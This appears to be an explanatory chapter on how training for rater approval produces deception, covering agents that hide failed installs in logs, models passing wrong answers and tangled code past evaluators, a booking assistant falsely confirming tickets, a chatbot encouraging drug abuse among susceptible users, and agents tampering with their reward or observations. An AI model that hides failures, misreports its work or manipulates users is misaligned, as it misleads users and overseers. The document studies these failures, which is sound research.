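An AI agent setting up a computer has to install Nvidia's graphics drivers, then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. The user sees only a log file. The drivers are worth 1 to her. A working CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can add an instruction to the CUDA command that discards any error messages. The log then shows a successful installation but not a failed one. If the agent hides a failure this way, the user loses a further *r*, because she dislikes having failures hidden from her.

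Suppose the log shows that the drivers went in and then nothing more. Either the agent stopped there, for a total of 1, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the failure, for a total of −4 − *r*. If she gives the second explanation probability *p*ₕ, the silent log looks to her as if it were worth 1 − *p*ₕ × (5 + *r*). A log with an open failure is worth −4. Hiding the failure therefore looks better to her whenever

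*p*ₕ < 5/(5 + *r*).

When *r* is 1, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83 percent. A user who is 80 percent sure that silence means a hidden failure will still reward the agent for hiding one, because the penalty for an open failure is 5, while the expected penalty for a silent log is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. The more she dislikes hidden failures, the less suspicious she has to be to deter them. If *r* is 5, just over 50 percent is enough.

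The table uses a 50 percent chance that CUDA installs successfully, with *r* at 1.

| What the agent does after the drivers | True value | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |

At 50 percent suspicion, RLHF selects the agent that hides its errors. The user overrates this agent by an average of 1.5, which is deceptive inflation. The agent does the work whether or not it hides errors, and CUDA fails just as often, so the true loss of 0.5 comes entirely from the user's dislike of hidden failures. At 90 percent suspicion, RLHF selects the agent that shows its errors.

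Making raters more suspicious can backfire when the task is harder. If CUDA has only a 10 percent chance of installing, the agent should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1, because an open attempt is worth −2.5 on average. But at 90 percent suspicion, stopping leaves a silent log that raters would value at −4.4, so RLHF trains the agent to make the open attempt. This is overjustification, in which the agent tries an installation that will probably fail only to avoid looking as if it has hidden a failure.

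Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, standard RLHF can't select the right policy, however suspicious the evaluator is. Trying and hiding any errors produces either a visible success or the same log as stopping, so it always looks better than stopping.

### A log that is too long

In the second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, the NumPy installer logs only errors, so a successful installation logs nothing. The agent can instead ask for a *verbose* log, which confirms success at length but is a nuisance to read. Compared with stopping after Python, a success with the default log is worth 5, a success with the verbose log 5 − *r*, and a failure −1.

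Here a silent log can mean that NumPy is installed or that the agent skipped the installation. The apparent values depend on the user's trust, which is the probability she assigns to NumPy being installed when the log is silent. The table again uses a 50 percent chance of success and *r* = 1.

| What the agent does after Python | True value | Apparent value, 10% trust | Apparent value, 90% trust |
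|---|---|---|---|
| Installs NumPy quietly | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Installs NumPy with a verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skips NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

RLHF gives the user verbose logs she doesn't want if her trust is below (*p* × (6 − *r*) − 1)/5, where *p* is the chance of success, and skips installing NumPy if her trust is above it. The threshold here is 30 percent. RLHF doesn't choose the quiet installation at any level of trust, because skipping NumPy produces the same log as a quiet success and never risks a visible failure, so it always looks better than installing quietly.

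The trusting user's case also shows that "overjustification" covers more than its name suggests. Lang and colleagues classify the agent that skips NumPy as showing both deceptive inflation and overjustification, although it hasn't justified anything. It meets the definition of overjustification because a user who is 90 percent sure that silence means success slightly underrates real quiet successes, and an agent that installs nothing has no successes for the user to underrate. An agent that gave up valuable work because its rater couldn't recognize the value would also meet the definition. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent informs its rater whenever it isn't deceiving her.

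Lang and colleagues checked both thresholds by running RLHF with a simulated user while varying *r* and her beliefs. In the CUDA example, the learned policy switched exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, it did so in all but four settings, where the agent kept using verbose logs although the formula predicted that it would skip the installation.

### Choosing differently, or knowing more

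Raters might try to correct for this by changing how they choose. Lang and colleagues give an example in which no pattern of choices makes real work the agent's best option, even if the rater understands the situation and chooses strategically. The agent can do real work, fake it or openly fail. Faked work always looks the same as real success, while real work occasionally fails visibly. If the rater favors attempts that look successful, faking produces them more reliably. If she favors visible failures, the agent does best to fail on purpose.

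The gap between apparent and true value closes if the rater knows the agent's policy and how the environment works, and reasons from this as an ideal Bayesian. Her judgments then average out to the true value, like those of the fund's owner who knew her assistant's policy. In the CUDA example, a user who knows that the agent hides every error will treat a silent log as a certain failure worth −5. With a 50 percent chance of success, the agent's apparent value is then 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, which is its true value, and the agent that shows errors is rated higher, at 3.5. The user could reach the same values without seeing any logs, by calculating each policy's average return directly.

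Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic. Training changes the policy repeatedly, and the rater would have to know each new version and revise her beliefs to match. A reward model fitted to her earlier choices still reflects the beliefs she held when she made them. If she formed those beliefs when the agent was reporting its errors, the reward model will keep scoring silent logs as probably free of errors after the agent has started to hide them.

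Using Bayes' rule is also not enough if the rater doesn't know the policy. In another of the paper's examples, a rater reasons correctly from a prior over possible policies, and chance, not the agent, decides whether an attempt starts well or badly. RLHF can still favor an agent that gives up reward to hide a bad start or to reveal a good one.

### Correcting for what the rater can't see

Part of the problem is that standard RLHF assumes the rater sees everything. If the developer knows exactly what the rater sees and what she believes when she sees it, the learning algorithm can look for a return function that predicts her choices when averaged over her beliefs. If she rates the robot hand highly because she thinks it is holding the ball, the algorithm attributes the rating to holding the ball, not to the hand's position.

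This works only up to a point, which Theorem 5.2 makes exact. Take the true return function *G* and add some other function *G*′. The rater's choices stay the same if

Σ *B*(*h* | *o*) × *G*′(*h*) = 0 for every observation *o*,

because the addition cancels out whenever she averages over what might have happened. Lang and colleagues assume that returns are sums of rewards for individual states, so *G*′ must be such a sum too. They call the set of all functions that meet both conditions the *ambiguity*. Feedback determines *G* up to a constant and the ambiguity, however much of it the learner collects. (In the notation of linear algebra, the ambiguity is ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**, where **B** is the matrix of the rater's beliefs and **Γ** turns rewards into returns.)

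In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing error messages, so the user's choices can fit more than one set of values. Suppose she thinks the two cases equally likely when she sees a success, and values both at 10. She would make the same choices if she valued success without suppression at 0 and success with suppression at 20, since the average is still 10. Even a learner with a perfect model of her beliefs might settle on the second set of values and train the agent to hide its errors.

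In the NumPy example, her ratings leave no ambiguity about what she values. Only the silent log could mean two things, and the learner can infer the value of skipping NumPy from how she rates other logs, such as those that show a failed installation. It can then use her rating of the silent log to calculate the value of a quiet success, provided she gives both explanations of that log some probability.

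Imperfect observation need not create ambiguity. Lang and colleagues describe a rater who receives one of two signals about which of two actions the agent took, and the signal is right two times in three. If the actions are worth −1 and 2, she judges the signals to be worth 0 and 1. A learner that knows the error rate can recover the true difference of 3. This is possible because the signals carry some information about everything she cares about, whereas a log that is identical in two different cases carries none about which of them happened.

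To test the correction, Lang and colleagues trained agents on a simulated user's exact choice probabilities, with *r* set to 1. They ran each case ten times and got the same policy every time.

| Task | Chance of success | User's belief about a silent log | Standard RLHF | Corrected RLHF | Truly optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Shows errors |
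| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Shows errors | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | Skips NumPy | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | Verbose log | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

Standard RLHF failed in all four cases, and the corrected version found the optimal policy in three. Lang and colleagues attribute the success on the harder CUDA task to luck, because the feedback was also compatible with return functions that would have led to other policies. The theory predicts only the two NumPy successes. The first CUDA case is more worrying, since the learner had a perfect model of the user and still trained the agent to deceive her.

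The correction can even do harm. Suppose an agent has three possible actions. Two are worth 0 and look the same to the rater, who considers them equally likely, and the third is worth 1 and looks different. Standard RLHF infers these values correctly and picks the third action. A corrected learner could infer that one of the first two is worth 5 and the other −5, which fits her choices equally well, and would then pick the action it values at 5. To avoid this, it would need a further reason to prefer one return function over the others that fit her choices, or a way to act cautiously when several fit.

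Lang and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.4 that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the return function the correction infers. The bound on that error becomes looser as the rater's beliefs come closer to being ambiguous.

### From whole histories to features

These results all concern idealized raters who compute expected values and choose according to a formula. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption optimistic and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad. The simulations also gave the learner the user's beliefs, information no developer has. Real people don't have beliefs of this kind, since nobody assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events on a computer.

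Lang and colleagues also assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment and not directly on the agent's actions. This excludes cases like the reserve fund, including one they mention, in which an AI manages someone's assets and assures her that they are growing when they aren't. Their CUDA example suggests a way to include such cases. In it, a failure with suppressed errors is a different state from an open failure, and an empty fund about which the assistant has sent a cheerful letter could likewise be a separate state. The theorem would then apply to letters too. But an assistant can write many more letters than an installer can write logs, and the developer would need to know what the owner believes after reading each one.

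Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, try to model the rater's beliefs more realistically. They assume that she thinks in terms of *features*, high-level properties such as whether a proof is correct. Every attempt has each feature to some degree, and its return is the sum of these degrees, each multiplied by how much she values the feature. Her feedback depends on the degrees she believes are present. This also covers a rater who sees everything but can't evaluate it, since she can read every line of a proof and still be wrong about whether it is correct.

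The ambiguity disappears when the reserve fund owner's beliefs vary enough from one observation to the next. Suppose she cares about how much money is in the account and how tidy the paperwork is. If every report leaves her believing that both are present to the same degree, the AI can learn only the sum of the values she places on them, and it could conclude that she cares only about paperwork. If some reports make her think that the paperwork is tidy and the account is empty, the AI can separate the two values. This works even if her beliefs are false, as long as the AI knows what they are.

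The developer doesn't have a list of the rater's features either. Lang and Forré show that an inexact belief model can replace the true one if it is free of ambiguity and can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. They suggest, but haven't tested, building one from a large pretrained model, because a simple linear translation might connect its internal features to the rater's. One difficulty is that the model would have to represent what the rater believes when she looks at an output, including her mistakes. If it correctly represented the account as empty but wrongly represented her as believing this too, the developer would misinterpret her approval in the same way as with standard RLHF.

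In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), the learning system, rather than the evaluator, lacks information. It can't see the user's goals or state of mind, and how well it learns what she wants depends partly on how accurately it estimates them. Li and colleagues (2026) object that methods like the 2024 correction need someone to specify the evaluator's possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't carry over to agents that work in open-ended language. The 2025 proposal would avoid this manual work only if a pretrained model can supply the beliefs. Developers can also try to reduce how much raters miss, by paying for some ratings from people who see everything or by finding ways to question the AI about what the rater didn't see.

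## What trained models do when user approval is the target

Lang and colleagues studied an idealized rater to work out which behaviors earn approval. Other researchers have trained real language models on approval, and many of these models learned to make their work look better than it was. It is harder to tell whether such a model aims to mislead anyone or has only picked up a habit that earned good ratings. The ratings are also ambiguous, because a thumbs-up can mean that the user feels good, thinks the work is good, or both.

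### Getting wrong answers past evaluators

In 2017, a simulated robot hand trained on human ratings only seemed to hold a ball. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues. The raters were judging how well the hand performed, and nothing suggests that its software represented them. It only repeated movements that had earned good ratings.

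Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that language models can get errors past people who are looking for them. They trained two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). One read a question about a long passage, picked one of two answers and argued for it. The other wrote Python programs to solve hard programming problems.

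One version of the training on questions used a reward model built from people's verdicts on such arguments, and another used a general one built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human verdicts on programs to build a reward model for them. Instead, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

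They then hired 35 freelancers to judge the answers and 10 computer science and engineering students to judge the programs. The freelancers had three minutes per answer and could read the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Judgments that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
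|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only the items that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after training, although the outputs were barely more often correct. In the first row, they ended up doing worse than chance. The students put slightly more effort into checking the programs written after RLHF, spending 558 seconds on them against 540 and writing slightly more tests.

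After RLHF, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and kept its arguments consistent. Before RLHF, it might start out defending one answer and end up defending the other. The programming model began writing tangled code that was hard to read, so the students relied on tests instead of reading it. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27 percent of the benchmark's full set of tests, while the program from before RLHF passed 58 percent of the full set.

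These rewards tracked judged quality, not how anyone felt. The programming model never received a human rating during RLHF, so it is hard to argue that it aimed to mislead people. It learned to pass simple tests, which people happen to rely on too. Wen and colleagues also tried a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It was very good at detecting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than chance on the model trained with RLHF. We would expect this if the RLHF model had no internal state corresponding to deception, but the probe may also have been detecting the wrong kind of state.

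When the researchers rewarded correctness instead of approval, the models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the errors became persuasive because what earned approval differed from what was correct. The study doesn't show how people with more time or different levels of skill would have done.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, could develop into tampering with its own reward. Wen and colleagues note that this experiment used deliberately flawed rewards that guided the model toward known kinds of misbehavior. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) add that the model very rarely progressed to the more severe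 forms. In their own experiments, they rewarded a model simply for pleasing its users, and the misbehavior was common.

### Lying about a failed booking

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta that had already had safety training. In each round, it talked to users simulated by a language model, which gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained it to produce more of what the users liked and less of what they disliked.

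In one setting, a user asks the assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to rate the assistant lower when it mentioned the error, and during training it learned not to mention it. Sometimes it claimed the booking had gone through. At other times it acted as if it had never tried to book anything, or suggested that the trip might be a bad idea, for instance because of the weather.

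This case closely resembles the reserve fund and the agent that hides a failed CUDA installation. The simulated users rated the outcome they believed they had gotten, before any of them could have turned up at the airport without a ticket. Talking a user out of the trip is different because it changes what she wants, so the failed booking matters less to her.

The assistant may have learned to make users believe that they have a ticket, or it may have learned only to answer a booking request with a cheerful confirmation. Letting users see the error message could help distinguish the two. An assistant that aimed at their approval should then admit the failure, while one with a fixed habit would keep confirming bookings that users could see had failed. Williams and colleagues report that harmful behavior learned in one situation consistently carried over to similar ones, and often to quite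 different ones, so if this is a habit, it is much broader than a stock phrase.

The researchers tried to prevent the lies by using GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful-looking conversations out of the training data. The assistant stopped claiming false success but learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. The filter had removed one rewarded behavior and left another in the data. That would have the same effect on a model with no aims, so the change doesn't show that the assistant wanted approval and looked for another way to get it.

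### Harm aimed at susceptible users

In a second setting, users tell a therapy chatbot that they are tempted to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs, and reward it for supporting them. The chatbot learned to encourage drug abuse, theft and violence. This reward is closer to felt satisfaction than the booking reward, because the users liked being encouraged and the chatbot had no failed work to hide.

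Real users would probably differ in their response to such encouragement, so the researchers next divided the simulated users into two groups. "Gameable" users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The others rewarded appropriate advice, and their descriptions suggested they made their own decisions.

Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving the rest appropriate advice. Encouraging everyone would have lost far more good ratings than it gained, so a chatbot that could tell the two groups apart would score highest. The result held even when the gameable users were no longer described to the chatbot as gullible.

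Ordinary checks can easily miss behavior like this. When 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot's scores on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training. Even when all users were gameable, these scores often didn't change.

In a third setting, simulated users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. They then had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic, but it shows that a model can improve its ratings by changing what users do as well as what they believe.

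The best evidence of an aim to manipulate comes from the reasoning of a chatbot trained with users of whom 10 percent were gameable. Williams and colleagues asked it to think in writing before it answered, which it hadn't done during training. It almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user, even if it had to misread her situation. Quite often it expressed a willingness to manipulate or deceive her for her own benefit, and in rare cases it gave an openly harmful motive. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answers. Williams and colleagues compare much of this chatbot's reasoning to how people justify what they are already inclined to do.

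Mixing standard safety data into the training hardly reduced the harmful encouragement, even when it made up 75 percent of the data, but it improved the chatbot's benchmark scores. Filtering worked better, though no version worked well in every setting. The researchers also trained models on interactions of up to ten steps, because some earlier work had suggested that longer horizons make manipulation worse. They found no significant increase in manipulation compared with one or two steps, which they attribute to unstable training. Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, learned the same kinds of behavior as Llama.

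The main limit of these experiments is that no real people took part, and the researchers had set up the simulated users to reward bad behavior. The results suggest that training will lead models to find such users if they exist, but they don't show how common such users are.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

Something similar happened in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version the day after that.

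In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback and called the resulting answers "overly supportive but disingenuous." On May 2, it gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes that looked beneficial individually, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

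User approval, which the model had partly been trained to win, also influenced the decision to release the update. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy directly. The company trusted the users' reaction and later called that the wrong decision.

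A thumbs-up doesn't record why someone pressed it, so the new signal mixed how satisfied users felt with how good they judged the answer to be. OpenAI combined this signal with other rewards, such as those for correct and safe answers. Neither account describes the model as hiding facts to win approval, and rewarding a style of conversation is enough to explain the behavior they do describe. The signal's contribution is uncertain because OpenAI changed several things at once and presents its explanation as an early assessment.

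The fixes in the first account included a plan to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Users would have time to discover that the praise was empty, but the target would still be satisfaction, so a lasting illusion would still score well.

### Answers that stop following the facts

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compared what a model told people with the information it had. In their simulated shop, the customer asked for a particular feature but could see only each product's price. The assistant had information about each product, and the researchers controlled what it was told about whether the cheapest one had the feature. They tested Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

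| What the assistant knew about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before RLHF | Claimed the product had it, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Evaluators gave more than 80 percent of the trained model's answers the top rating for satisfaction, which Liang and colleagues report as a 48 percent increase. The reward is described as satisfaction but works much like a judged outcome. An answer can please a customer by making her believe she has found the product she wants, and the rating comes before she can learn otherwise.

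The model might have made more false claims because training had confused it about the products. To check, the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions and treated the probability it gave to each answer as its belief. They found that it had mostly stopped reporting what it believed and was much less confused than its claims suggested.

Their *Bullshit Index* puts a number on this. It takes its name from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to the truth. The index is

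1 − |*r*|,

where *r* is the correlation between how likely the model thinks a statement is and whether it claims the statement is true. A model that says what it believes has an *r* near 1, and a model that says the opposite has an *r* near −1, so both have an index near 0. A model whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs has an index near 1. RLHF raised the index by 0.285.

Liang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model became more indifferent to the truth, which would make its behavior more like a habit of saying yes than a plan to deceive. But the index can't distinguish the two. A fund manager who reported success almost every year would also have an index near 1, because his claims would hardly vary, and he could be lying deliberately in each bad year. The model also wasn't completely indifferent, since it still claimed a feature less often when it knew the feature was absent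 than when it didn't know.

RLHF also made the assistant mislead people more subtly. It did more *paltering*, which is misleading someone with literally true statements, and made more vague, empty and unsupported claims. An assistant for the reserve fund would be paltering if it truthfully praised the fund's past returns but left out this year's losses. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each behavior hurt the decisions people made after talking to the assistant. Paltering lowered the study's measure of user benefit by 0.49 before RLHF and 0.89 afterwards, while the damage from unsupported claims stayed about the same.

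The effects were much smaller outside the shop. In 2,400 other scenarios, the four kinds of misleading language increased by only about 8 to 10 percent. Such language is also hard to identify, as human annotators barely agreed on which responses contained it. Still, the AI judge that did the labeling matched the majority of annotators in 70 to 90 percent of cases.

Models can also become more misleading without further training. When the researchers instructed GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to serve both a user and an institution with its own interests, unsupported claims rose by about 26 percent in each model. A model with two principals can therefore mislead one for the sake of the other.

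### How people rate flattery

Training on approval encourages sycophancy only if people approve of it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that they do. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51 percent of tested Reddit posts where the forum's community had decided that the writer was in the wrong.

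Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants read about a conflict and an AI's response to it, and in the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. People who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9 percent higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* under the same title reports three experiments with 2,405 people.

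The higher quality ratings suggest that people thought the sycophantic answers were better advice, and didn't just enjoy them. A model trained on such ratings would learn sycophancy even if every rater tried to reward good advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, object that these experiments compare a sycophantic AI with a non-sycophantic one, so they don't show how using AI compares with not using it. They asked 1,500 people to make ten decisions each, drawn from 30 tasks such as choosing investments and sharing money. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or went straight to the decision.

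The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Even so, talking to it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. On tasks with a correct answer, talking to it also made participants slightly more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82 percent expected the chatbot to push people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery.

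When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the 29-point difference rose to 59 points, and people with opposite leanings moved less toward each other. But they didn't end up significantly further apart than people who hadn't talked to a chatbot. Participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable.

In other studies, the effect on judgment depends on the task and on how sycophantic the model is. Conlon and Schwardmann describe a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues in which standard models did not affect political attitudes, but openly sycophantic ones sometimes did. They also cite evidence from Batista and Griffiths (2026) that AI can make people more likely to look for confirmation when they are trying to discover a hidden rule.

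Accuracy may even lower users' approval of an assistant. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave the model GPT-5.4-mini four personas. One put accuracy first, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. On a test in which a user kept pushing for a different answer, the accuracy-first persona was right 81.9 percent of the time, the uninstructed one 59.6 percent and the most sycophantic one 8.7 percent. Yet the 398 people who discussed policy or revised emails with these personas found the accuracy-first one less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others.

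The sycophantic personas didn't get significantly higher ratings than the uninstructed one. Naveed and Fain also found no significant differences in how often people changed their opinions or in how good their finished emails were. However, each persona had only about 50 participants per study, too few to rule out modest effects. The accuracy-first persona also had instructions to point out problems and disagree when appropriate, so its low ratings may partly reflect its manner.

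These studies disagree less than they appear to. The sycophantic model in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment endorsed users about as often as commercial models do. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average of 54 others, and Naveed and Fain's uninstructed persona agreed with users' stated views 72 percent of the time on one benchmark. People preferred this level of sycophancy to a model that challenged them more, but they didn't want more sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to the level users like best. If so, training on approval would tend to keep models there and penalize a model that disagreed with users more often, even if it was more accurate.

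These preferences are averages, though. The sycophantic chatbots followed the same instructions with everyone, while a model trained on ratings can learn which users to flatter, as the therapy chatbot did.

People can recognize sycophancy when asked to rate it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots more than two standard deviations higher for sycophancy than less sycophantic ones. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a qualitative study of ChatGPT users, describes some who didn't mind it and valued the chatbot's validation as emotional support in difficult times. Others had wanted their work to be good, and they lost motivation and began to question it when they realized that their confidence rested on flattery.

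## Defining utility over the world instead of over observations

The models in these experiments learned from signals that depended on how their work looked to a rater or scored on a simple test. An AI that aimed at the work itself would have to care about things it can't observe directly, as people routinely do. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard gives the example of caring about his dogs' happiness even when he can't see them. He can't hear them either, so he concludes that they are resting in the kitchen, relying on a mental model built from earlier observations. If he watches a film, his eyes receive false information, but he knows that films are make-believe, so his beliefs about the dogs don't change.

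### From observations to a model

Hibbard proposes that an AI should calculate its utility in two steps. Write *h* for everything the AI has done and observed so far. It first looks for the model of its environment that best explains *h*, which is the program *q* with the highest

*P*(*h* | *q*) × *ρ*(*q*),

where *P*(*h* | *q*) is the probability that *q* would produce these observations in response to these actions, and *ρ*(*q*) is a prior that favors shorter programs. The AI then calculates

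*u*(*h*) = Σ *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *v*(*h*, *z*),

where *z* is a sequence of hidden states that the environment may have gone through and *v* is the value of that sequence. The AI's actions have to be part of *h*, because an AI that ignored them couldn't foresee that some of them would leave it blind.

In one of the paper's two examples, the environment contains something like a switch that is either on or off. It keeps its setting for four time steps, and then a coin toss decides the next one. The AI can see the switch, and at each step it bets on the next setting, scoring 1 for a correct bet and 0 for a wrong one. The AI also has a simple delusion box that it can set to show "on" or "off."

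During a training period, the AI only learns about its environment. If it uses the box for a step or two and then stops, it sees the earlier setting again. Something outside its view must have stored that setting, so its model has to include a switch separate from its observations. The AI can then have a goal about the switch, even though it receives only observations. Its designers can't refer to the switch directly, because the model doesn't exist when they write the utility function. Instead, they describe it as "the environment variable that is observed," and the AI matches that description to the switch once it has a model.

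After training, an AI that keeps watching knows the next setting three times in four and guesses the fourth time, so it averages (3 × 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it leaves the box on, it loses track of the switch, so every bet is a guess and it averages 0.5. If its utility depended on the setting it sees instead of on the switch, it could show itself whatever it had bet on and score 1 every time.

| What the bet is about | Average score if the AI keeps watching | Average score if it leaves the box on |
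|---|---|---|
| The setting it sees | 0.875 | 1 |
| The switch itself | 0.875 | 0.5 |

In the other example, the AI bets on a variable it never sees. Two on/off variables it does see run through a cycle of seven steps. Two such variables have only four combinations, too few to distinguish seven steps, so the AI infers that there is a third. The cycle has a 1 percent chance of being disturbed at every step, so the AI has to keep watching to know the third variable's value.

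In these examples, the AI avoids the box only because it needs information. With the switch, it needs to look only once every four steps, and it could use the box in between without losing any utility. *Model-based Utility Functions* notes that in a fully predictable environment, an AI with an accurate model would no longer need observations. The design therefore gives an AI a reason to stay informed when that helps it, but not to keep its principal informed.

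Hibbard acknowledges that two examples also don't prove that every AI of this kind will avoid deluding itself. The AI's model has to be accurate too. In his 2013 note on wireheading, Hibbard remarks that someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. He considers such failures much simpler than wireheading, and they would ruin an AI with any kind of utility function.

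### Judging plans by current standards

An AI that can't gain by faking its observations might still gain by changing how it scores them. Suppose the reserve fund's assistant can edit its own scoring program so that every balance scores 10. If it picks plans by predicting the scores it will receive, it will make the edit. If it applies its present scoring program to the futures it predicts, a future with an empty fund scores 0, even though the edited program would score it 10.

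In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Abram Demski calls agents of the second kind *observation-utility agents*, a design that goes back to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. Hibbard gives similar reasons for not becoming a methamphetamine addict. As an addict he would no longer care about his health or his wife, but he makes the decision with the values he has now. Similarly, he proves that an agent that can rewrite itself never changes its utility function if it makes only changes that strictly improve its prospects, it discounts the future at a constant rate, and nothing in its environment can read or alter its program.

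An AI that judges plans by its current utility function can still gain by manipulating the information that the function scores. Demski describes an AI that has learned from examples to recognize successful bridge-building in what its camera shows. It could play a video of bridge-building in front of the camera, and its current utility function would give this plan the highest score because it scores only images. An AI that is supposed to build real bridges therefore has to judge its plans by its current utility function, and that function has to take the AI's model of the world as input.

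That function can reflect uncertainty about what the principal wants. *value learners and wireheading* describes some of Dewey's agents as having a probability distribution over utility functions, which they revise in light of what they do and observe. Such an assistant could start out unsure how much risk its principal accepts and learn this from her. But an AI that learns values from observations can also influence those observations. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has some values while it is learning others, and these can make it less willing to learn the new ones or more likely to manipulate the process.

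### Treating reward as evidence

Rewards are convenient because a principal only has to indicate how satisfied she is, without defining what she wants. Everitt and Hutter tried to keep this convenience while removing the AI's motive to tamper with its rewards. In their scheme, called *value reinforcement learning*, the AI tries to maximize an unknown utility function over states of the world and treats each reward as evidence about that function.

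This change accomplishes nothing by itself, as one of their examples shows. An AI is playing chess, and a judge sees the board and gives a reward of 1, 0 or −1. The AI can move to a neutral position or to one in which it loses. It knows that the judge values the neutral position at 0, but it isn't sure about losing. It thinks there is a 2/3 chance that losing is worth −1, which is correct, and a 1/3 chance that it is worth 1. The expected value of losing is therefore 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the AI should choose the neutral position.

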